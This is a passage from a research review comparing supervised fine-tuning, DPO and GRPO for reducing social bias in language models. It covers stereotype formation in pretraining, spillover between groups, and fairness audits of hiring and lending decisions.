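| Model and training | Can't tell | Against the stereotype | Following the stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B chat, untrained | 17.8 | 36.1 | 46.1 |
| DeepSeek 7B chat, SFT | 0.9 | 45.4 | 53.7 |
| DeepSeek 7B chat, DPO | 28.6 | 32.1 | 39.2 |
| Qwen3 8B, untrained | 24.5 | 25.7 | 49.8 |
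| Qwen3 8B, SFT | 1.7 | 38.6 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3 8B, DPO | 17.3 | 28.6 | 54.1 |

SFT nearly eliminated "can't tell" replies, probably because the training targets were definite statements about people. When Qwen3 named someone, it followed the stereotype 66 per cent of the time before training, 61 per cent after SFT and 65 per cent after DPO. SFT slightly reduced the model's reliance on the stereotype but taught it to guess. Including some "the text doesn't say" answers in the dataset might have prevented the guessing, so part of DPO's lead may come from the choice of SFT targets.

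DPO also did better than SFT in five of the six models on a test of open-ended conversations. It generalized more widely, since training on gender items alone worked about as well as training on all four kinds of bias. Neither method changed scores for reading, common sense or truthfulness by more than two percentage points in the four models tested. But the average BBQ score for four simple prompting methods was higher than the SFT and DPO scores in every model.

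### BiasDPO and BiasGRPO

Two other studies report gains from preference or reward training, but neither has an SFT baseline. The earlier one, *BiasDPO* (Allam, 2024), trained Microsoft's 2.7-billion-parameter Phi-2 on about 1,100 prompts, each with a biased and an unbiased answer. Allam wrote the first examples by hand, used GPT-4 to generate more and then reviewed them.

Accuracy on BBQ rose from 0.50 to 0.65, and average toxicity on a set of provocative prompts fell from 0.17 to 0.11. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose from 0.42 to 0.45, so there was no sign of lost knowledge. On BOLD, which measures toxicity in text about different groups, toxicity rose from 0.014 to 0.016 for race and from 0.047 to 0.061 for religion, although Allam reports improvement on every benchmark. The BBQ gain is also somewhat inflated, because Allam tried several loss functions and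 values of β and chose the combination with the highest BBQ accuracy.

*BiasGRPO* (Reddy, Yang and Zhai, 2026) extended this dataset to 20,999 prompts, each with a favourable and an unfavourable completion. About half are questions in Allam's style, most of them newly generated by three commercial models. Nearly all the rest are the openings of real online comments, cut after eleven tokens. The remaining 999 are questions that don't give enough information to answer, so the favourable completion is "Can't be determined."

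Their preferred method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), uses only the prompts. The model writes four answers to each one, and a separate scoring model, called a reward model, rates them from 0 (most biased) to 1. Each answer's advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the four scores) / (standard deviation of the four scores)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. If four answers score 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, the model learns to favour the last one, even though all four are rather biased. DPO with fixed pairs doesn't use the model's own answers in this way.

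Reddy and colleagues compared GRPO with a variant of DPO and with PPO, an older method that judges each answer against a second model's estimate of its expected score. These are the results for Phi-2, with BBQ and TruthfulQA in per cent:

| Test | Untrained | DPO | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOLD, toxicity | 0.029 | 0.022 | 0.027 | 0.014 |
| Provocative prompts, toxicity | 0.028 | 0.023 | 0.026 | 0.020 |
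| BBQ, ambiguous questions | 27.5 | 28.2 | 30.0 | 31.2 |
| TruthfulQA | 38.4 | 39.4 | 39.3 | 39.4 |

GRPO halved toxicity on BOLD, but the trained model still got more than two-thirds of the ambiguous BBQ questions wrong. The researchers did not test disambiguated questions. BBQ accuracy reached 37.8 per cent with eight answers per prompt instead of four. On Llama 3.2 3B, GRPO again lowered toxicity, but all three methods slightly reduced BBQ accuracy, GRPO the most (from 48.7 to 47.2 per cent).

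The favourable completions could have been used directly as SFT data, so the missing comparison with SFT would have been easy to run. Without it, we can't rule out that these gains came as much from the prompts and answers as from the ranking or scoring.

### The work behind each kind of data

An SFT example needs one good answer, while a preference pair needs two answers and a judgement between them, but annotators can rank answers that models have already written. In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) paid about $0.0023 for each machine-written SFT answer and $0.0011 for each machine-made preference judgement. For human work, they cite estimates of $0.50 to $1.00 per answer and $0.67 per judgement. At those human prices, ranking saves little, though careful answers on sensitive subjects probably cost more to write.

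Generating a useful bad answer can be hard. For *GenderAlign*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5 to write good answers to 8,000 questions about gender and a weaker Llama model to write bad ones. Human evaluators found that 99.7 per cent of the good answers were free of gender bias, but only 50.4 per cent of the bad ones were biased. About half the pairs therefore contrasted a better-written answer with a worse one instead of a fair answer with a biased one. Preferred answers can also be biased. In a popular public dataset of ranked answers, the same researchers found gender bias in 293 of the 3,154 preferred answers about gender.

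The people who rank answers may share a bias too. Ferrara and colleagues simulated annotators who favoured answers signed with names associated with a particular group. The model used both kinds of name equally often before DPO, but used the favoured kind with a probability of 0.96 afterwards. Adding an estimate of the annotators' bias to the loss removed 81 to 95 per cent of the shift. But developers can't tell from the rankings alone whether all the annotators share a bias or the favoured answers are better, so they still have to decide how often each kind of name should appear.

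A reward model takes more work to set up but can then score any number of new answers. Reddy and colleagues trained theirs by having commercial models pick the most and least biased sentence in each of 9,000 sets of four. Reward models can have biases of their own. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that leading reward models favoured text that went against stereotypes about race and religion, but favoured text that matched stereotypes about gender and profession. Across 24 models, those with higher scores on a standard benchmark tended to be worse at avoiding gender stereotypes (correlation −0.37).

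### Why SFT usually comes first

Developers often run SFT before preference training because ranking works poorly on answers that the model rarely writes. If a base model gives a suitable answer once in a million attempts, doubling that answer's probability makes almost no difference. SFT can make such answers common, and ranking can then refine the choice among several plausible ones. The DPO loss also measures change from the frozen copy of the model, so it helps if that copy already writes in roughly the right way.

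Raghavendra and colleagues used more than 1,000 training runs on models with fewer than 10 billion parameters to test how to divide a fixed number of examples between SFT and preference training. With fewer than 1,000 examples, SFT alone worked best. With more, the best mixtures usually had a larger share of preference data. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples with a quarter for SFT did about as well as 20,000 with three-quarters for SFT.

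Leaving out SFT hurt results most in mathematics, where base models often gave a bare answer instead of working through the problem. Starting with SFT on less than 10 per cent of the examples improved results by 15 to 20 per cent. The gain was more gradual for instruction following, which Raghavendra and colleagues treat as a matter of style.

None of their tasks concerned bias, but the pattern fits the experiments above. Mahesh had only 750 examples and wanted an unusual kind of sentence, which favoured SFT. Xu and colleagues had thousands of pairs and models that already gave all three kinds of reply, which favoured DPO. Respectful wording may also be more like style than mathematics, which would help explain why Allam could improve Phi-2 without an SFT stage.

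## Whether the change reaches decisions, other groups and the model's associations

A model fine-tuned to write more respectfully may still associate groups with the same traits as before, treat groups missing from its fine-tuning data no better, or judge loan and job applications unequally. Researchers have studied all three possibilities, but often in models whose fine-tuning had little to do with bias, so much of the evidence is indirect.

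### When a model learns its stereotypes

A model acquires most of its stereotypes very early in pretraining, according to *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*. The researchers tested more than 780 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Their most detailed results are for OLMo 2 1B, a small open model with public checkpoints from pretraining, a shorter mid-training stage, SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. These are its scores on the 1,677 pairs of the revised CrowS-Pairs, where 50 is ideal:

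| Checkpoint | CrowS-Pairs |
|---|---|
| Before training | 46.09 |
| 0.5 per cent of pretraining | 54.86 |
| 6.8 per cent of pretraining | 58.08 |
| End of pretraining | 59.69 |
| End of mid-training | 59.75 |
| After SFT | 59.09 |
| After DPO | 59.93 |
| Final model | 59.69 |

The score rose by 13.6 points during pretraining, and 88 per cent of that rise came in the first 6.8 per cent of the steps. SFT then lowered it by only 11 pairs, and DPO more than reversed the drop.

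Some categories changed more, in both directions. After SFT, the score for race fell from 60.0 to 56.7, closer to neutral. The score for nationality rose from 53.2 to 56.5. The score for sexual orientation fell from 48.4 to 40.9, a difference of only seven pairs.

The researchers relied on sentence probabilities because the smaller models tended to pick particular answer letters on BBQ regardless of the question. Such a model can get a bias score near zero while still assigning higher probabilities to stereotyped sentences.

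The researchers also checked whether the model's stereotypes followed word combinations in the pretraining text. They measured how strongly pairs such as "Italy" and "lazy" go together there, using pointwise mutual information:

PMI(u, v) = log₂ [ P(u, v) / (P(u) × P(v)) ]

If two words appear near each other four times as often as chance would predict, their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is 2. The researchers subtracted the PMI of the anti-stereotyped combination from that of the stereotyped one. The larger this difference was in the text, the more the model tended to favour the stereotype, even after they allowed for word frequency and sentence length. This correlation appeared within 2,000 steps and remained after post-training.

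### Swapping internal activity between models

A model's score could stay the same even if the way the model produces it changed, so the researchers also examined the internals of three small models (OLMo 2 1B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B). They used pairs of sentences such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent" in place of "lazy". They measured the model's preference as the log-probability of the first sentence minus that of the second, adjusted for length.

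They ran each sentence three times. In the first run they recorded the model's internal activity. In the second they added random noise to the word "Italy", which removes much of the cue for the stereotype. In the third they kept the noise but restored the recorded activity at one word and one layer. The share of the preference that came back is

recovery = (restored − noisy) / (original − noisy)

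Suppose the preference is 0.30 originally, 0.10 with noise and 0.25 after the restoration. The restoration recovers 0.15 of the 0.20 lost to noise, or 75%, so that point in the network carries much of the information behind the preference.

The important points in the models were nearly the same before and after post-training. The researchers then inserted recorded activity from the base model into the post-trained version, and vice versa. Recovery was about as high as with a model's own activity, which is good evidence that post-training left the stereotyped associations largely intact. The strength of the preferences changed modestly. For professions, it rose by 14.1 per cent in OLMo 2 and 9.7 per cent in Qwen2.5 but fell by 8.9 per cent in Llama 3.2.

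The researchers conclude that effective debiasing has to happen during pretraining. That goes further than their evidence, because they studied only general-purpose post-training, not fine-tuning aimed at bias. They also found no easy remedy when they compared 25 pretraining datasets. Removing Reddit from one dataset brought gender scores closer to 50 on both benchmarks, but it moved race scores in opposite directions on the two.

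Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, also found that pretraining affects bias more than fine-tuning does. They mostly studied errors of judgement rather than demographic bias, such as preferring a treatment with a 90 per cent survival rate to one with a 10 per cent mortality rate. They fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each other's instruction data and scored every combination on 32 such biases. Models with the same base had more similar patterns of bias than models with the same fine-tuning data.

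Individual scores could still change a lot. One measure of whether prior beliefs distort logical judgements runs from −1 to 1. Both base models scored close to zero on it, but after their original fine-tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50.

### When the fine-tuning data matter more

For classifiers, the fine-tuning data seem to matter more than pretraining. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, fine-tuned RoBERTa on two tasks, naming a person's occupation from an online biography with the pronouns removed (more than 400,000 biographies) and flagging toxic comments from Wikipedia discussion pages.

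The measure for each occupation was the share of "she" biographies that the classifier labelled correctly, divided by the same share for "he" biographies. If the ratio for surgeons were low, a recruiter using the classifier might overlook women who are surgeons.

The researchers altered the model before fine-tuning by adding noise, removing a gender direction with SentenceDebias, or replacing all the pretrained weights with random ones. None of these changes did much to reduce the occupation classifier's bias. However much SentenceDebias they applied, the classifier was still about 1.3 times as likely to recognize a surgeon described as "he" as one described as "she". Even without pretraining, the pattern of bias across occupations was almost the same (correlation 0.93), although accuracy fell from 86.3 to 80.4 per cent.

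In a regression, the ratio was more strongly associated with the fine-tuning data than with the pretrained model's bias. A 10 per cent increase in the prevalence of "she" biographies in an occupation was associated with a 6.5 per cent higher ratio. A change in the pretrained model's pronoun bias as large as the one SentenceDebias achieved for nurses was associated with a change of only 0.5 per cent in the ratio.

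Steed and colleagues used equal numbers of "she" and "he" biographies for each occupation, but the bias hardly changed, probably because the remaining biographies still described women and men in the same job differently. They did not try counterfactual augmentation, which would have evened out the descriptions too.

Pretraining also mattered more for toxic comments. When the researchers deleted every comment that mentioned an identity term, the bias disappeared only in models without pretraining. The pretrained model labelled the single word "gay" as toxic, an association it must have learned in pretraining.

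### Why the two findings are compatible

General SFT data teach a model to answer requests. Few of the examples affect whether "lazy" is more likely than "diligent" after the name of a country, so training on them does little to change those probabilities. In the biography task, every example affects the decision that the researchers later measured. The part of the network that makes the decision also starts from random weights, so the labelled examples largely determine what it does.

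The two studies also measured different outputs. A model can score one sentence higher than another without that difference affecting how it classifies biographies. A classifier can also learn an unfair rule from its labels even if it starts with no stereotypes.

Fine-tuning can change associations too, given enough relevant data. Steed and colleagues found that RoBERTa's associations mostly followed the fine-tuning data after fine-tuning. This is consistent with the large drops on bias tests in some experiments on gender-neutral and LGBTQ+ text. It is unclear whether such training replaces the old associations or only hides them. Repeating the activity-swapping experiment on a model before and after bias-targeted SFT would help settle this.

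### Explicit and implicit bias

If fine-tuning only covers up an association, a model should do well when a question makes the stereotype obvious and worse when it doesn't. Psychologists similarly distinguish explicit bias, which a person can report, from implicit bias, which shows up in indirect tasks such as sorting words quickly.

Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues adapted one of these tasks for language models in 2025. The model receives a shuffled list of words about careers and families and must write a man's or a woman's name, such as "Ben" or "Julia", beside each. The score is

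score = share of career words given to Ben + share of family words given to Julia − 1

so a fully stereotyped answer scores 1, a fully reversed one scores −1 and an even split scores 0. Models that showed little bias on direct questions had significant scores for 15 of the 21 stereotypes tested.

Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated the test on those 15 stereotypes with models from 2024 and 2025. Each model answered 50 times per stereotype, with and without writing out its reasoning first. These are the average scores:

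| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4.1 and o3) | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.462 | 0.461 |

Claude's scores of 0.589 and 0.181 correspond to stereotyped choices for about 79 and 59 per cent of the words, respectively. The Claude result is the easiest to interpret because it compares the same model with reasoning switched on and off, whereas the OpenAI figures compare two different models.

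Apsel and Jones also ran the test with neutral words such as "restore" and "cause", which tend to appear near positive and negative words respectively, and reasoning did not lower those scores. They suggest that reasoning leads some models to apply the values they learned in post-training, which cover social groups but not words like "cause". They could not test this explanation because most of the models are proprietary and their post-training is not public. If it is right, SFT on fair answers might affect a model more when it reasons before replying.

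One weakness of the word test is that it forces a choice. Apsel and Jones also acknowledge that a lower score may not mean less bias elsewhere, and they leave open how well the scores predict what models do in real applications.

*Aligned but Blind* (2025) reports a seemingly more alarming result from comparing base and aligned versions of a model, where alignment means general training to behave well. Alignment reduced explicit racial bias, but in an indirect task, the share of responses that linked "black" rather than "white" with negative words rose from 64.1 to 91.4 per cent.

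However, "black" and "white" are also colours. When the prompts included names associated with race, the figure for aligned models was only 38.5 per cent. The researchers conclude that alignment had made the model more likely to read the ambiguous words as colours, so it did not treat the question as one about race. Overlooking race is a weakness where race matters, but the 91.4 per cent shouldn't be taken as a measure of prejudice against Black people. Apsel and Jones offer a similar explanation for why reasoning hardly changed their scores for skin tone.

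### Spillover to other groups

Training aimed at one group can change how a model treats another. Paraschou and colleagues trained Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on BBQ's gender questions and then tested them on the other categories. They used DPO with QLoRA, so their results don't apply directly to supervised fine-tuning.

They set aside a fifth of the gender questions for testing and turned each of the other 3,847 into two pairs of answers. Each pair had the correct answer as the preferred one and a different wrong answer as the rejected one. For example, if the text didn't reveal which of two teachers was better, "not answerable" was preferred to "the female teacher" in one pair and to "the male teacher" in the other.

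Average accuracy rose in all three models, by about 3 to 4 percentage points on ambiguous questions and by 5 to 26 points on disambiguated ones. Part of Mistral's large gain came from following the answer format more reliably. But on ambiguous questions about physical appearance, accuracy fell significantly in every model. In Llama, it also fell for sexual orientation and disability.

To test significance, the researchers counted the questions that changed from wrong to right (b) and from right to wrong (c), and for larger counts computed

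χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

If 20 answers improved and 60 got worse, χ² would be 1,600/80, or 20, and the probability of so large a difference by chance would be well below 0.001. But the formula treats each question as independent, and BBQ's questions are not, because they are built from templates. The published p-values therefore understate the uncertainty, although the same decline in three models is unlikely to be a coincidence.

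The decline in accuracy also doesn't show that the models became more prejudiced about appearance, since a wrong answer may go against the stereotype. The training included many questions on which naming a person was correct and "not answerable" was the rejected answer, so the models may have started naming someone too often, the opposite of overusing "unknown". That would not explain why accuracy fell most on questions about appearance.

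Paraschou and colleagues leave open whether other training methods cause the same spillover. SFT doesn't use rejected answers, so its spillover could differ in size and pattern. It can still cause harm, and PHI-1.5 scored worse on queerness after Bartl and Leavy's gender-neutral training. Chand and colleagues found frequent spillover in ten models with four other methods, ranging from prompts to direct edits of the weights.

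A suitable test for SFT would train a model on a few groups and then retest every group. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) does this for cultural values. It fine-tunes each model on survey answers for the five demographic profiles that model represented worst, then retests all 63. For bias, researchers would also need to report whether the new errors follow stereotypes.

### Hiring, lending and advice

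The most direct way to test whether fine-tuning changes a model's decisions would be to give it identical applications under different names, both before and after fine-tuning it on a curated dataset. Benkirane and colleagues did something similar with medical cases, but most studies of hiring and lending test only finished models.

*LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) comes fairly close to testing whether fine-tuning on curated data makes a model's decisions fairer. The researchers fine-tuned models to make predictions from tables of data, using either the original data or data adjusted by standard fairness methods. The fine-tuned models were significantly fairer than models given a few examples in the prompt in 72.2 per cent of comparisons, and adjusting the data helped further. However, the models were trained on the same prediction tasks used to test them, so the study doesn't show whether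 training on respectful prose would make decisions fairer.

Even a model trained on decisions may not learn to decide fairly. *Fair Like Us?* (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune two models on people's judgements about how to divide resources fairly. The judgements did not refer to demographic groups. Phi-4-14B improved on some questions by giving the most common human answer whether or not the division was fair. Gemma-3-27B's accuracy fell by more than 40 per cent on questions that required comparing divisions. The researchers blame the small size of the available datasets, not SFT itself.

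Audits of finished models suggest that decisions have changed over time. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) had 14 models screen matched résumés. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured applicants with White-associated names by 2.12 percentage points. The models from 2024 onward showed either no significant gap or a gap of 0.37 to 3.01 points in favour of applicants with Black-associated names.

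The researchers suspect that post-training first overcorrected the bias and later became more balanced. That is plausible, but one early model is weak evidence of a trend, and the later models were also larger and had newer pretraining data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of post-training. If the researchers are right, fine-tuning can overcorrect in decisions as well as on bias tests, and an employer who used an overcorrected model would still treat applicants unequally.

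Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, found almost no racial gap in mortgage decisions by Google's Gemma-3-12B. They created 1,500 pairs of applications with the same financial details, including income and credit score, but with names associated with Black or White Americans. The model approved 27.27 per cent of the White-associated applications and 27.13 per cent of the Black-associated ones. Only 22 pairs got different decisions, 12 favouring the White-associated name and 10 the Black-associated one. Because so few pairs differed, the 95 per cent margin of error on the gap is about 0.6 percentage points, small enough for the audit to have detected a gap as large as GPT-3.5-turbo's in hiring.

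This does not show that post-training made the model fair, because the base version of Gemma also treated both groups alike. It approved every application, including the riskiest.

The post-trained model still represented the difference between the names internally. Tripathy and Buckmann measured the difference in the model's internal activity between the two versions of each application and averaged it across applications. This difference grew through the layers, then almost vanished near the end. When they amplified it in the middle layers for applicants with White-associated names, nearly all of 32 approvals became denials. Shifting the model's activity in the opposite direction for applicants with Black-associated names had little effect on its decisions.

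They conclude that the model suppresses racial information instead of removing it. However, the original difference was only about 1 per cent of the size of the model's normal activity, and they multiplied it by up to 40. Amplification that strong may reveal little about ordinary decisions. As a control, they repeated the test with pairs of names from the same racial group and saw far fewer changed decisions, but the difference they amplified was also much smaller. The one-sided result is harder to dismiss, since general disruption would probably have affected both directions.

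Other lending studies did find unequal decisions. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) describes one by Cook and Kazinnik in which simulated applications stated the applicant's race, and the models' racial gaps were larger than historical ones. Equal decisions when a name implies race don't guarantee equal decisions when race is stated, or the reverse.

*AgentFairBench* (2026) cites an audit with 42 prompt templates in which prompts using names associated with Black women received the least advantageous advice. It also describes work by Karvonen and Marks, who found that instructions to avoid bias reduced hiring gaps in simple tests but stopped working when the prompts included realistic detail. Fine-tuning could fail in the same way, so a test of a fine-tuned model needs full-length résumés and job descriptions as well as short templates.

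### Whether later training undoes the change

Developers often fine-tune a model again for a new task, and this could weaken or remove an earlier reduction in bias. Jin, Barbieri and colleagues tested this with classifiers in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2021). They fine-tuned a model on one or more tasks with an added penalty for bias, then replaced its final layer and fine-tuned it on another task without the penalty. The tasks included detecting hate speech and toxic comments, guessing occupations from biographies, and working out whom a pronoun refers to.

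The resulting models kept some of the benefit and were less biased than models that had skipped the first stage, though Jin and colleagues say that challenges remain. Their first stage penalized bias directly, a stronger intervention than ordinary SFT on curated text, so the result may not hold for the datasets in the earlier sections.

Steed and colleagues see their results as broadly consistent with this, because in both studies fine-tuning could partly overwrite what a model had learned before. But the same process may well restore bias if a company fine-tunes a carefully debiased model on its old hiring decisions.

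Tripathy and Buckmann found that a tiny amount of deliberate further training could make Gemma's mortgage decisions racially unequal. They also cite earlier work in which models lost their safeguards when developers fine-tuned them for other purposes. Neither result measures how often ordinary fine-tuning brings demographic bias back.

Measuring how much of the debiasing survives further training requires a control, because unrelated training may change a model's bias by itself. Researchers could fine-tune the original model and the debiased one on the same unrelated data, then compare the gap between their bias scores before and after. Suppose the original model scores 20 and the debiased one scores 8, a gap of 12. If further training changes the scores to 18 and 12, the gap is 6, so half of the benefit remains.
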